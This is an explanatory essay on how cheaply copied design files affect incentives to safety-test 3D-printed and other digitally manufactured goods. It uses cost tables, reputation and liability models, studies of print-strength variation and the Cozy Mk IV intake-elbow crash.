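# Safety incentives when physical goods can be copied at almost no cost

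## What does zero marginal cost mean for physical things, and how near is it?

Digital manufacturing is the production of physical objects by machines that follow instructions in a computer file. A 3D printer can build a plastic bracket this way, a DNA synthesizer can build a gene, and a factory full of programmable machines can switch from brackets to bicycle saddles when someone loads new instructions. A design file is the digital description from which a machine can make the object (EU law calls it a digital manufacturing file). Anyone who has the file can send it to anyone else for free, and the recipient can make the object without dealing with its designer.

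Traditionally, the company that designed a product also built it, tested it, put its name on it and paid when it hurt someone. When one party designs a product and another makes it, it is less clear who has a reason to test it, who could stop a dangerous design from spreading, and whom an injured person could sue. How serious these problems get depends a good deal on how cheap it has actually become to make things.

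### Fixed cost and marginal cost

A fixed cost is one that a producer pays once, however many copies it makes, such as the cost of design, testing or a mould. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more copy. If the fixed cost is F and the marginal cost is c, then n copies cost F + cn in total, or F/n + c each.

Prusa Research, a Czech maker of 3D printers, has made the plastic case around a printer's display by both injection moulding and 3D printing. Its *Injection Molding vs. 3D Printing* gives the actual costs. In injection moulding, a machine forces molten plastic into a metal mould. The mould cost about €6,000, and each case then costs €0.18. A printed case needs no mould and costs €0.25 to €0.32. The table adds a computer program for comparison, assuming a programmer charged the same €6,000 to write it.

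| Cost per copy | 1 copy | 1,000 copies | 80,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moulded case | €6,000.18 | €6.18 | €0.26 | €0.19 |
| Printed case | €0.25–0.32 | €0.25–0.32 | €0.25–0.32 | €0.25–0.32 |
| Program | €6,000.00 | €6.00 | €0.08 | under €0.01 |

A moulded case is very expensive if only one is made, because the mould has to be paid for first, but very cheap per case if a million are made. A 3D-printed case costs the same per case at either volume. A computer program is the only one of the three whose cost per copy approaches zero as more copies are made.

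The number of units at which moulding becomes cheaper than printing depends on the part and on which costs are included. Prusa Research puts it at around 80,000 cases, which is near the top of the range. The mould pays for itself after about 86,000 cases if each print costs €0.25, but after about 43,000 if each costs €0.32. The company notes that this comparison ignores labour, electricity, downtime and the price of the machines. Other estimates are much lower. *Injection Molding vs. 3D Printing*, from the online manufacturing marketplace Xometry, puts the crossover between 250 and 2,000 parts. An older calculation by Hopkinson and Dickens, which appears in *Survey on Additive Manufacturing, Cloud 3D Printing and Services* (2017), came to about 14,000 units for one part and 600 for another.

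The first two rows of the table also leave out the cost of design and testing. Suppose a laboratory charges €6,000 to check that the display case won't catch fire. Someone who prints 1,000 cases and pays for the test spends at least €6.25 on each. Printing removes the fixed cost of a mould but not that of validation, which means showing by test or analysis that an object made from a design does its job safely.

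### The argument that goods will go the way of music

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, made the best-known case for expecting a large change in *IP in a World Without Scarcity* (2015). He argued that the internet cut the cost of copying and distributing information effectively to zero, and that 3D printing, robotics and synthetic biology would do the same for many physical goods and even services. In his view, these technologies, like the internet, make production and distribution radically cheaper and separate the design of a thing from its manufacture.

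The argument depends mainly on separating a product's design from the machine that makes it. Money spent on a mould is tied to one product, and money spent on a car plant is tied to a few. A printer isn't tied to any particular product, so nearly everything specific to the product is in the file, which can be copied at almost no cost, like a song or a film.

In *Scarcity, regulation, and the abundance society*, Desai and Lemley (2023) dispute economists' standard worry that people will develop too few goods that cost almost nothing to copy. The reasoning behind the worry is that competition pushes price down towards marginal cost, which is roughly zero for information, so whoever paid to develop it can't earn the money back. Patents and copyrights are a remedy because they make copies artificially scarce. Desai and Lemley argue that the prediction failed online. Copyright owners brought some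 50,000 lawsuits without stopping the copying, and people went on to produce more music, video and text than ever, much of it for free. Desai and Lemley expect product designs to follow the same path.

This is good evidence about creativity, but it may not apply as well to safety, because someone who happily gives away a design for a bicycle pedal may not want to break fifty pedals in a test rig.

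Desai and Lemley are mostly wary of regulation. They expect established firms to use rules to bring scarcity back. Their main example is California, which tried in late 2021 to cut what it pays for home-generated power by about 80 percent and to add a grid charge of about $60 a month for a typical solar customer. They also grant that some synthetic biology products will probably stay heavily regulated, and that the cost and delay may call for some way to recoup the investment. This concession matters more here than their complaint about incumbents, because approval is a fixed cost that a firm will struggle to recover if rivals can copy the approved design for free.

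### From file to object

A 3D printer builds an object in layers. Software called a slicer cuts a three-dimensional model into thin horizontal slices and turns each slice into a path for the print head. In the most common kind of printer, a heated nozzle follows that path and lays down melted plastic, then rises a fraction of a millimetre and begins the next layer. *The Replicator and the First Amendment* (Langvardt, 2014) gives the example of a cone, which the printer builds as a stack of circles, each slightly smaller than the one below. The same printer can make other shapes from other models. Some industrial machines work with metal instead, for instance by melting layers of powder with a laser.

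A DNA synthesizer works from a file of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical bases of DNA. In the standard method, the machine anchors the first base to a solid surface, washes in the next base, lets it bond, rinses, and repeats. Each new base carries a removable chemical cap that stops another from attaching before its turn. A few strands miss their base in every round, so if 99.5 percent of strands take up each base, only about 37 percent are complete after 200 bases. Manufacturers therefore make short strands and join them into whole genes with enzymes. Desai and Lemley describe how customers can get DNA made without owning a synthesizer, by uploading their own sequence to a company that "prints" it.

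Software-defined manufacturing is production in which general-purpose machines switch products by loading new instructions. Computer-controlled mills were cutting metal to digital designs long before 3D printing became cheap. A current example is the print farm. *出口暴涨近110%！又一中国造，成广交会“顶流”* (2026), a story by reporters for China's state broadcaster on the news site 凤凰网, describes farms that connect hundreds of printers to one cloud system, which assigns the jobs. Customers can order a single piece. The head of one Shenzhen firm said that a drawing finished during the day can go through a trial that night, with the product ready the next day. By comparison, Prusa Research says a new mould can take three to four months. Print farms are still a narrow version of software-defined manufacturing, because they shape one family of materials, and a product with a motor, a battery and a circuit board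 needs much more than that.

### What still costs money

The first costs to consider are material and machine time. *The Manufacturing Crossing*, from RapidMade, a company that makes parts to order, gives a rule of thumb that printing 10,000 parts costs roughly 10,000 times as much as printing one, because every cubic centimetre takes up machine time. Its example is the housing of a video-game controller, which costs $19 to $24 even when the operator packs the build chamber as efficiently as possible. The housing is bigger than the display case and made by a different process, but comparing its cost with 25 cents gives some idea of how much the simple sum leaves out.

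Machine time also costs more when machines sit idle. Hopkinson and Dickens assumed that printers run 90 percent of the time. A later calculation in the *Survey on Additive Manufacturing, Cloud 3D Printing and Services* assumed 57 percent, and added higher labour costs and overheads. The Shenzhen firm reports 98.3 percent for its own machines. A printer in a spare bedroom probably runs only a few percent of the time, though its owner may not count the idle hours as a cost.

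Many parts also need finishing, such as smoothing or dyeing. Someone has to inspect them to confirm that they came out right, and this matters more for parts that have to bear more load. Energy is a smaller cost for a desktop machine, but the nozzle and the plate under the object have to stay hot throughout the job.

Home printing takes less skill than it did in 2014, when Langvardt could describe it as slow, hard to learn and limited to shoddy materials. Today even a budget machine detects tangled or exhausted filament (the plastic thread that feeds the nozzle) and resumes after a power cut. Materials have improved less at the bottom of the market. FIRST's *Budget Printers (Under $400 USD)*, a guide for school robotics teams, advises against using nylon, polycarbonate or fibre-reinforced filament, the tougher plastics that load-bearing parts often need, in one of the most popular cheap models,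 Bambu Lab's A1 mini. Turning a file into a working result is harder still in biology, because a tube of DNA does nothing until someone with laboratory skills puts it into a cell.

### How many machines, and at what price

By Langvardt's figures, an entry-level printer cost just under $1,000 in 2014, and plastic cost about $15 a pound. Makers101's *Is the Bambu Lab A1 Mini Worth It for Beginners in 2026?* lists the A1 mini at $199 and the larger version at $259. Industrial metal printers cost far more. Stevenson (2026), in *Chinese 3D Printer Exports Surge 90% in First Half of 2026*, puts the average one that China exports at more than $60,000, and China exported only 760 of them in six months.

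The number of 3D printers in the world is uncertain. Bill Decker, executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, estimated for the Associated Press that the world had 30,000 machines in 2012 and has over 3 million now (ABC News, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, 2026). His current figure looks much too low. According to *China's 5 Million-Printer Export Year Signals Desktop AM at Scale*, Chinese customs officials counted 5.03 million exported printers in 2025, up from roughly 535,000 in 2017. Stevenson reports another 3.6 million in the first half of 2026, up 90 percent on a year earlier. Unless most of those machines are in warehouses or landfill, the world has several times as many as Decker estimated.

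The pace of growth is also uncertain. CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026) reports that worldwide shipments of printers under $2,500 rose 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026, well below the customs figure for the half-year. CONTEXT also attributes a growing part of the demand to print farms, so the number of printers is a poor guide to how many households make their own things.

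Some writers expect robots and AI to push costs down much further. Desai and Lemley foresee general-purpose machines doing for free many services that people are now paid to perform. If that happened, it would reduce the labour needed for finishing and inspection. Lemley's 2015 article predicted that cheap local printing of goods and genes would arrive "not next year, but certainly in our lifetimes".

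Beebe (2019), in *Intellectual Property Law and Post-Scarcity Society*, thought that legal writing about 3D printing, his own included, had been caught up in hype, and that adoption wide enough to count as a new industrial era was far off. He added that one should also question one's own scepticism, and printer sales since then have supported that advice. But his main claim has held up so far. Moulds are still better for long production runs, and Local Motors, one of the optimists' prime examples, planned to sell a largely 3D-printed car for $18,000 to $30,000 but turned to self-driving shuttles instead and failed at that. Desai and Lemley report this in a footnote and maintain that the idea itself did not fail. They also give a better reason for caution. Cheap computing created new demand, such as cryptocurrency mining, that used up much of the newly abundant computing power, and cheap manufacturing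 could similarly use up plastic and electricity.

### Free designs, cheap objects

For now, designs can be copied for free, but objects still cost a little to copy. In *China leverages high tech manufacturing for global edge* (2026), a representative of one Chinese printer company told China Daily that the company's library holds more than 100,000 designs, and that a household could not print a tenth of them in the printer's lifetime.

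Dangerous objects are still easier to control than dangerous files. A file can spread worldwide in an afternoon, and nobody can recall it. Making an object takes a machine, material, time and often a company that accepts the order, and at each of those points someone could examine the job and refuse it. Langvardt expected regulators' main concern to shift from goods to files as manufacturing costs approached zero. While objects still cost something to make, regulators can act on both.

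A safety incentive is any reason, such as profit, reputation, liability or regulation, that makes someone spend money or effort on preventing harm. Free designs weaken the profit motive through free riding, which means relying on others to pay for something that benefits everyone, such as testing. In the display case example, a firm that paid for the fire test and sold 1,000 cases would have to charge at least €6.25 for each to break even. A rival who downloaded the tested file could charge 25 cents.

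Courts impose liability in two main forms. Under negligence, a person pays for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for a defective product pays for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. Product law developed around companies that design goods and sell them to strangers. Desai and Lemley expect it will have to change once the people who produce goods are also the people those goods might injure.

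## Who has a reason to test a design that anyone can copy?

Companies test their products mainly because customers might stop buying a bad one, or a court might make them pay if it hurts someone. Both reasons can weaken when anyone can copy a design. How much they weaken depends on the price of the design, the number of copies and the designer's wealth.

### How reputation keeps quality up

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep its promises about quality if no court can enforce them. In their model, buyers can judge a product only after they buy it. They then tell everyone else what they found, and never again trust a firm that cheated.

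Suppose a seller makes one bracket a year and charges p for it. A strong bracket costs c_H to make, and a weak one that looks the same costs c_L. By cheating, the seller saves c_H − c_L this year but gives up a profit of p − c_H in every later year. A profit of $1 a year forever is worth 1/r dollars, where r is the discount rate, meaning the yearly return the seller could earn by investing elsewhere. At 10 percent, that comes to $10. Honesty therefore pays only if

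(p − c_H)/r ≥ c_H − c_L

The left side is the value of the future profits, and the right side is the one-time gain from cheating. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* (Rasmusen and Perri, 2001) expresses the same condition as a minimum price, (1 + r)c_H − rc_L. If the strong bracket costs $5 to make, the weak one costs $3, and the interest rate is 10 percent, the minimum price is $5.20. The 20 cents of profit each year is then worth $2 in total, which is what the seller would save by cheating once.

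If competition pushed the price down to $5, the seller would have no future profit to lose, and cheating would always be profitable. Klein and Leffler compare the premium above $5 to "protection money" that consumers pay to get what a firm has promised them. A buyer who understands this will be suspicious of a low price.

The model assumes that buyers know who the seller is and that the seller expects to stay in business. These assumptions fit shared designs badly. If buyers can't identify the seller, a bad product slightly damages the whole industry's reputation but hardly affects the seller's own. If everyone knows which year will be the seller's last, the seller will cheat that year, so buyers will pay only for low quality then. The seller therefore has no reason to be honest the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Someone who uploads one design under a pseudonym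 and then moves on to another hobby has no reputation to protect and no future sales to lose.

General-purpose machines may weaken the incentive further. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm has more to lose by cheating if it owns equipment that it can't resell or use for anything else. A mould is that kind of equipment, but a 3D printer can be resold or used to make other products.

### A $50,000 test

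Making a stronger bracket adds to the cost of every unit, but a test is a fixed cost. Rasmusen (1989), in *A Simple Model of Product Quality with Elastic Demand*, briefly considers a fixed cost that firms pay every period, and concludes that they will cut quality if that cost absorbs their whole margin. But sellers must pay his fixed cost to stay in the market, and can't avoid it by cheating. The following condition adapts Klein and Leffler's model by making the test the fixed cost.

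A designer releases a new version every year, pays F to test it, and sells n copies at price p. Making a copy costs nothing. Skipping the test saves F once and then loses a profit of np − F in every later year, because buyers find out and leave. Testing pays if (np − F)/r ≥ F, which simplifies to

np ≥ F(1 + r)

If testing costs $50,000 a year and each copy sells for $2, the designer needs to sell 27,500 copies a year, for revenue of $55,000, to have a reason to test. That leaves a profit of $5,000 a year, which at a discount rate of 10 percent is worth $50,000, the same as the saving from skipping one test. A designer who gives copies away can't reach this revenue at any volume.

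Suppose that one untested copy in 10,000 injures someone, that each injury costs $100,000, and that the test would catch the flaw. The expected harm is then $10 per untested copy, so the $50,000 test benefits society if more than 5,000 copies are made. Between 5,000 and 27,500 copies, the test is worth doing but the designer has no financial reason to do it. At 20,000 copies, for example, the designer saves $50,000 by skipping the test and exposes people to $200,000 of expected harm.

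The gap exists because the test prevents $10 of harm per copy while the designer earns only $2. A price of $11 would close it. Buyers might pay that much if they are the people at risk, since a tested copy is then worth $10 more to them than an untested one. They have less reason to pay when the danger is to a passer-by or a neighbour's child. They can also free ride, as with the fire-tested display case, by getting the tested file from someone who didn't pay for the test.

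Both thresholds fall if one test stays valid for years. If the design never changes and sells the same number of copies every year, the gain in reputation covers the cost of the test above 2,500 copies a year, and society gains from the test above about 450. The private threshold is still five and a half times the social one.

In the bracket model, the number of copies sold doesn't change a seller's incentive to cheat, because a seller of a thousand brackets has a thousand times as much to gain by cheating as a seller of one, and a thousand times as much to lose. *Reputational Economies of Scale, with Application to Law Firms* (Iacobucci, 2012) describes this trade-off. But skipping a test saves the same $50,000 at any volume, while the profit at risk grows with sales.

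*Reputational Economies of Scale* (Klerman, 2018) adds that size also matters because bad quality often goes unnoticed. A firm that sells many unsafe products will probably cause an accident soon, while a firm that sells a few may go undetected for a long time. In the $50,000 example, this barely changes the threshold if every injury becomes public, since 27,500 untested copies will very probably injure someone within the year. If people trace only one injury in a hundred back to the design, the threshold under Klerman's formula rises to about 65,000 copies, and a designer who cheats at that volume can expect to go undetected for well over a decade.

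### Melons and medicines

Real buyers rarely know what a test costs or how many copies a designer sells, so they can't tell whether the price is high enough to keep the designer honest. Rasmusen and Perri extend the model to buyers who don't know sellers' costs, and find that a firm that can produce quality cheaply may prove itself by spending conspicuously, for instance on advertising. This works because a firm planning to cheat and disappear wouldn't have the many years of sales that an honest firm needs to earn the money back.

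Bai (2024), in *Melons as Lemons*, tried something similar with 60 watermelon sellers in 60 markets in the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang. Sellers could tell sweet melons from bland ones better than chance, but their customers couldn't. Households said they would pay about 28 percent more for premium melons, yet every seller offered a single unsorted pile at one price. Bai gave some sellers cheap stickers to mark their better melons, others an expensive laser-cut label, and the rest neither. She then measured the melons' sweetness for eight weeks.

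Sellers with the laser label offered sweeter melons, charged more and made 30 to 40 percent more profit. The stickers had little effect. Bai also paid some sellers a temporary bonus for quality, and after the bonus ended only those with the laser label kept the quality up. The next season Bai no longer provided the laser labels, and sellers in all the markets went back to selling melons in undifferentiated piles. In an earlier version of the paper, Bai (2021) explains that an individual seller's extra profit was too small to cover the fixed cost of the technology.

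This is much like the problem of the $50,000 test. Buyers paid for quality once they had a credible signal, but no single stall sold enough melons to justify the equipment. A "tested" badge on a design-sharing website has the same weakness as the stickers if any uploader can add it by ticking a box. Reputation works more easily for melons than for bicycle parts, because a customer learns at the first bite whether a melon is sweet, while a badly designed bicycle part may hold for two years before it snaps.

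Generic medicines offer evidence about a product that many firms may copy. The University of Notre Dame's *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry* reports research linking more competition among manufacturers to laxer quality standards and more recalls. A later study compared generics made in India with matched ones made in the United States. According to Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, the number of severe adverse events was 54 percent higher for the Indian drugs, a difference driven by drugs that had been on the market longer. Gray, one of the researchers, suggested that older drugs keep getting cheaper and that the pressure to hold down costs can compromise their quality.

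That fits the model, but age is only an indirect measure of thin margins, and any corners these firms cut were in manufacturing a known drug. The work also shows that the producer can be hard to identify. Ball (2025), who worked on both studies, told a US Senate committee that it is nearly impossible to explain why a drug is of low quality without knowing where it was made. If researchers struggle to trace a pill to a factory, patients have little chance of punishing the factory by buying elsewhere.

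### When designers have to pay for accidents

In theory, liability can align the designer's incentive to test with society's in the $50,000 example. Suppose a court makes the designer pay for every injury. Each untested copy then costs the designer $10 in expected damages, so above 5,000 copies, testing costs less than paying for accidents. This threshold is the same as society's and doesn't depend on the price of the design.

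However, liability does little to deter a designer who has too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Such a person or firm is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person will treat a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have. In Shavell's model, people with very low assets take no care under strict liability, and above some level of assets, people take more care the more they own.

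A designer with $5,000 will never buy the $50,000 test. They can't afford it, and even if someone lent them the money, they would be spending $50,000 to protect $5,000. A designer with exactly $50,000 would also do better to skip the test. At 10,000 copies, the chance of at least one injury is about 63 percent, so they expect to lose about $32,000 without the test, which is less than the $50,000 they would certainly lose by paying for it. Only a designer with more than about $79,000 would expect to lose less by testing.

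Dari Mattiacci (2003) notes that the effect of low assets depends largely on the kind of precaution. In Shavell's model, people can take a little more care or a little less, so someone slightly poorer is usually only slightly less careful. But a designer either runs a laboratory test or doesn't, so one whose assets fall just below the threshold for testing spends nothing on it.

The liability rule a court applies may also matter. Shavell finds that people with few assets have a stronger incentive to take care under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a careful person isn't liable, whereas under strict liability care only makes them less likely to have to pay. But he treats care as effort that costs no money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, finds the opposite when care costs money, as a laboratory test does. So negligence may be better for getting a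 hobbyist to spend an evening checking a drawing, and strict liability for getting a small firm to pay a laboratory, but neither rule can make someone who has $5,000 pay $50,000.

Insurance would help if designers bought it. The person with $30,000 in Shavell's example has little reason to buy it, because seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. A government could make insurance compulsory. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) finds that this tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. That seems promising for testing, since an insurer can ask for the laboratory's report. But the paper also warns that such requirements may keep people with few assets out of an activity they ought to take part in.

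### Whether people go on sharing

A designer facing liability can test the design, risk paying damages or stop distributing it. When copies sell for $2 each, stopping is often the cheapest option. Revenue doesn't cover the test below 25,000 copies, and it never covers the expected damages of $10 a copy. A solvent designer who expects to sell 15,000 copies would lose less by testing than by risking damages, but would lose money either way. Unless the price can go up, that designer will probably withdraw the design.

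Someone who shares a design for free has no revenue. Suppose a hobbyist with $5,000 in assets gets $500 worth of satisfaction from sharing a design. If 1,000 people make it, the chance of an injury is about 10 percent and the hobbyist's expected loss is about $480, so sharing is just about worth it. If 10,000 people make it, the expected loss is about $3,200, and the hobbyist would do better to keep the file private. Liability can therefore make the hobbyist stop sharing, even though they have too little money for it to make them test. They also can't control how many copies people make.

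Whether withdrawing the design is a loss depends on how much its users value it. If 10,000 users get $3 of value each, the total benefit is $30,000, which is less than either the $100,000 of expected harm or the $50,000 cost of a test, so people are better off overall without the design. If they get $15 each, the benefit is $150,000, and the design is worth having even untested, though testing it would be better still. A solvent hobbyist would withdraw it in both cases.

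To decide whether someone should engage in a risky activity, Shavell compares the expected harm with the benefit to that person. This is reasonable for a power company, which charges for its electricity, but less suitable for a free design, because nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Liability then makes the sharer pay for any harm the design causes, even though nobody pays them for its benefits.

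### Who does the work when everyone benefits

Users could also test designs themselves. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models a system whose reliability depends on the efforts of several people, each of whom weighs the cost of their own effort against their own benefit from a working system. He distinguishes three ways in which their efforts can combine:

| Case | What determines reliability | Who makes the effort | Closest match for a shared design |
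|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of everyone's efforts | The person with the most to gain relative to their costs | Testing |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Everyone, but only as much as the person with the least to gain relative to their costs | Manufacture |
| Best shot | The largest effort | The person with the most to gain relative to their costs | Design |

Testing depends mostly on total effort, since hours of testing add up whoever does them, and free riding is worst in such cases. In Varian's model with identical people, adding more of them increases the total effort that would be best for the group, but the total effort they make stays the same. The $50,000 test is worth $10 to each person who makes one copy. With 10,000 such people it is worth $100,000 in total, but no single person would pay $50,000 for it.

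One large user can change this. A hospital that planned to print 6,000 copies for its own use would avoid $60,000 of expected harm by testing, so it would pay for the whole test itself, and everyone else could benefit if it published the result. The designer may count on this, publishing an untested version and waiting for a big user to find the faults. Varian shows that when people act in turn, the first can sometimes leave all the work to the next, and that the system is never more reliable than if they had acted at the same time.

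Design is closer to a best-shot problem, in which the result depends on the best contribution. If fifty people upload designs for a bracket, forty-nine of the designs can be mediocre without doing harm, provided that users can tell which one is good. Manufacture is closer to a weakest-link problem, because an object can fail through bad plastic, wrong printer settings or careless assembly, however good the file is. Nobody gains from being much more careful than the least careful person in the chain. If some people find it harder to be careful than others do, a longer chain is more likely to include someone who finds it hard.

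*Economics*, a chapter from a textbook on security engineering, applies the model to software. Its examples are the security architect (best shot), the most careless programmer (weakest link) and the search for vulnerabilities (total effort). The chapter concludes that a growing software company should hire more testers, and fewer but better programmers. The same probably applies to physical designs assembled from many people's parts, where the design work itself starts to depend on the weakest link.

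The three cases also call for different liability rules. For total effort, Varian would put the whole cost of failure on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. For testing, this will often be the designer, who can run a test once so that thousands of users don't each have to repeat it. For weakest-link cases he favours a negligence rule, because everyone has to take care and a person who expects full compensation has no reason to. His model assumes that the liable person can pay, but the designer with $5,000 can't, so liability may not persuade the person who can test most cheaply to do it.

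### When low costs mean high margins

The incentive to test is much stronger if prices stay up. If each copy costs c to make, the condition for testing becomes n(p − c) ≥ F(1 + r), so the incentive depends on the profit per copy. The table uses the same $50,000 test and 10 percent discount rate.

| Price per copy | Cost per copy | Profit per copy | Reputation pays for the test above |
|---|---|---|---|
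| $2.00 | $1.80 | $0.20 | 275,000 copies |
| $2.00 | $0 | $2.00 | 27,500 copies |
| $0.20 | $0 | $0.20 | 275,000 copies |
| $20.00 | $0 | $20.00 | 2,750 copies |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | never |

Suppose a seller charges $2 for an item that costs $1.80 to copy. If the cost of copying falls to zero and the price stays at $2, the seller's margin rises from 20 cents to $2, so each sale can cover ten times as much testing. If the price falls to 20 cents, the margin is the same as before, and if it falls to zero, the incentive to test disappears. Cheaper copying therefore weakens the incentive to test only to the extent that it lowers the price by more than the cost.

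Competition often pushes down the price of goods that are easy to copy. *Economics* gives the example of encyclopedias. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $1,600 in print, Microsoft then sold its rival *Encarta* for $49.95, and Wikipedia is free. Patents can prevent this, and buyers may pay more for a file from its original source if they trust the brand. A subscription also helps if customers are paying for prompt updates and support that a copied file doesn't include. Suppose a designer sells 100,000 copies a year at $2 and spends $50,000 a year testing every version. The remaining $150,000 a year is worth $1.5 million at a 10 percent discount rate, so it would be foolish to risk it to save $50,000 on testing.

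Skipping the test would be less foolish if customers couldn't leave. High prices encourage quality in Klein and Leffler's model because buyers stop buying from a seller who cheats, but some things that keep prices high also make it hard for buyers to leave. Suppose only 2 percent of those 100,000 customers would leave after a scandal, because switching is a nuisance. The designer would lose $4,000 a year, worth $40,000, and would come out ahead by skipping the test once. *Economics* attributes the poor security of early Windows partly to a race for this kind of dominance, in which it made sense for Microsoft to ship early and fix problems later. A patent or a brand is probably better for safety than technical lock-in, as long as buyers have another product to turn to.

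A company may also have a reason to test designs it gives away if it sells other products under the same brand. Rasmusen (2016), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, studies firms that put one brand on several products. If customers who get a bad product stop buying the whole range, the profit on one product gives the firm a reason to maintain the quality of the others. A printer manufacturer might test the free designs in its library because a dangerous one could reduce its printer sales.

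Rasmusen finds that this works only for a firm with a monopoly on at least one of its products. Under competition, the profit on each product is just enough to keep the firm honest about that product, with nothing left over to guarantee another. A printer manufacturer with close rivals may be in that position. Even a very profitable manufacturer couldn't test every design, since testing a library of 100,000 designs at $50,000 each would cost $5 billion. It would have to limit testing to designs that many people print and that could seriously hurt someone.

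## Does testing a design once make every copy safe?

Printed objects differ from one another even when they come from the same file, so testing one gives only partial evidence about the rest. The $50,000 test in the previous section looked cheap because that section treated one test as covering every copy, which works for a computer program because its copies are identical.

### One file, five printers

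Kuznetsov, Tavitov and colleagues (2019), in *Hardware Factors Influencing Strength of Parts Obtained by Fused Filament Fabrication*, printed the same hollow bar on five desktop printers. They used one brand of PLA, the most common printing plastic, and set every nozzle to the same temperature. Then they bent each bar until it broke. They had printed the bars upright, so bending pulled the layers apart, the direction in which printed parts are weakest. The table gives the average strength at the slowest printing speed, in megapascals (MPa), a unit of force per area.

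| Printer | 0.1 mm layers | 0.2 mm layers | 0.3 mm layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimaker 2 | 49 | 39 | 13 |
| 3DQ mini | 45 | 28 | 10 |
| Prusa i3 MK3S | 42 | 49 | 30 |
| Delta WASP 2040 | 40 | 36 | 27 |
| Ultimaker 2, modified by the researchers | 46 | 50 | 42 |

The choice of printer hardly affected the strength of bars printed in thin layers, but with thick layers the best printer's bars were four times as strong as the worst one's. The main cause was the distance between the motor that feeds the plastic and the nozzle that melts it. The two printers with the weakest thick-layered bars push plastic through a flexible tube at least 70 centimetres long, and too little gets through when the job calls for a faster flow. The Ultimaker's thick-layered bars came out about a fifth too light.

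Print speed had opposite effects on different machines. Printing three times as fast cut the strength of the Prusa's 0.2 mm bars from 49 to 24 MPa, but raised the strength of the modified machine's bars from 50 to 66 MPa. A designer who tested only on the modified machine might recommend printing fast, and a Prusa owner who followed that advice would get a part about half as strong as one printed at the slower speed.

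These are small samples from 2019 hardware, with five bars per setting and one machine of each model. Two machines of the same model can also differ. In *A Collaborative Process Parameter Recommender System for Fleets of Networked Manufacturing Machines* (2025), ten people each assembled the same model of printer from a kit. Differences in alignment, tension and wear change how such machines vibrate, which affects print quality.

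The plastic also affects a copy's strength. *Overview and Comparison of PLA Filaments Commercially Available in Europe* reports that PLA from different makers, printed on the same machine, differed by up to 17 percent in tensile strength, the pull it takes to break a sample. In *Optimization of Mechanical Properties Using Fused Deposition Manufacturing Technique*, the strength of PLA ranged from 34 to 64 MPa depending on the layer thickness and the direction of printing. In *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* (2026), which used a printer that fuses nylon powder, samples were less stiff the closer they were printed to one side of the chamber, and one from that side broke before anyone could test it.

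Laboratory testing adds some variation too. *The Influence of Certain Operating Conditions of the FDM Process* cites an experiment in which PLA seemed 30 percent stronger when the testing machine pulled it faster. A strength figure on a design's web page therefore means little unless the page also gives the printer, plastic, settings, direction and test method.

### How many copies to break

Suppose a designer prints a part n times, tests every print, and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent once n reaches about 3/p. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one print in 10,000 fails, the designer would have to test about 30,000 prints without a failure, which is impractical for a part like a bicycle pedal.

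Measuring each print's strength takes far fewer prints than checking only whether each one passes. With 0.25 mm layers, the Prusa's bars averaged 46 MPa, with a standard deviation of 2.9. If strengths follow a bell curve, a load of 35 MPa, about 3.7 standard deviations below the average, would break about one bar in 10,000. The 3DQ's bars averaged 23 MPa with a standard deviation of 9.1, so 3.7 standard deviations below the average is a negative number, and no load would be light enough to meet the target of one failure in 10,000 on that machine and setting.

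Five bars are too few for a calculation like this. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Porosity Prediction in AM Using FDM* cites aerospace guidance that recommends 10 to 15 specimens from each of three to five batches, or 30 to 75 in all. The alternative is to inspect every copy without breaking it. The same study used X-ray scans to look for gaps inside three small cubes, and each scan took 75 minutes. Scanning every copy may be worthwhile for an aircraft part, but not for a 25-cent display case.

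### The Cozy Mk IV accident

On 18 March 2025, a pilot was returning to Gloucestershire Airport in a Cozy Mk IV, a small kit-built aircraft with its propeller at the back. About 500 feet up on the final approach, he opened the throttle and found that the engine had lost all power. He cleared a road and a line of bushes, landed short of the runway and hit part of the airport's instrument landing system. He had minor injuries, but the aircraft was destroyed.

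The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026) found that a plastic elbow in the engine's air intake had softened in the heat and collapsed, which choked the engine. An earlier owner had bought the 3D-printed elbow at an air show in the United States. He understood from the vendor that it was ABS plastic with carbon fibre, and that its glass transition temperature, at which a hard plastic turns soft, was 105°C. Investigators tested two samples of it and measured 52.8°C and 54.0°C.

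The elbow in the aircraft's plans is made of glass fibre and an epoxy resin that softens at 84°C, with a thin aluminium tube at its inlet that helps it keep its shape when hot. The printed elbow had no such tube, but when the owner compared the two, it looked like an improvement because it could stand 105°C.

The AAIB did not determine what the plastic was. In AvBrief's *3D-Printed Part Failure Causes Cozy Mk IV Crash*, Daniel Lodge, who built his own aircraft from a kit, argues that the measurements are what one would expect from PLA. He may well be right, but the PLA that Kuznetsov and colleagues used softened at 70°C, so even knowing that the plastic was PLA would have given only a rough idea of the temperature at which it would soften.

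The Light Aircraft Association (LAA), which assesses modifications to amateur-built aircraft in the UK, also missed the elbow when it reviewed the new fuel system the owner had submitted. The LAA approved the system in 2022 after flight tests, but its engineers didn't know about the elbow because the owner had left it off the parts list.

The elbow collapsed after the new system had flown for 37 hours, so those flights had not shown that even this copy was safe. The AAIB thinks extending the airbrake under the aircraft may have drawn hot air from around the exhaust down over the elbow. If so, the elbow could survive many ordinary flights and still fail when the pilot used the airbrake with a warm engine.

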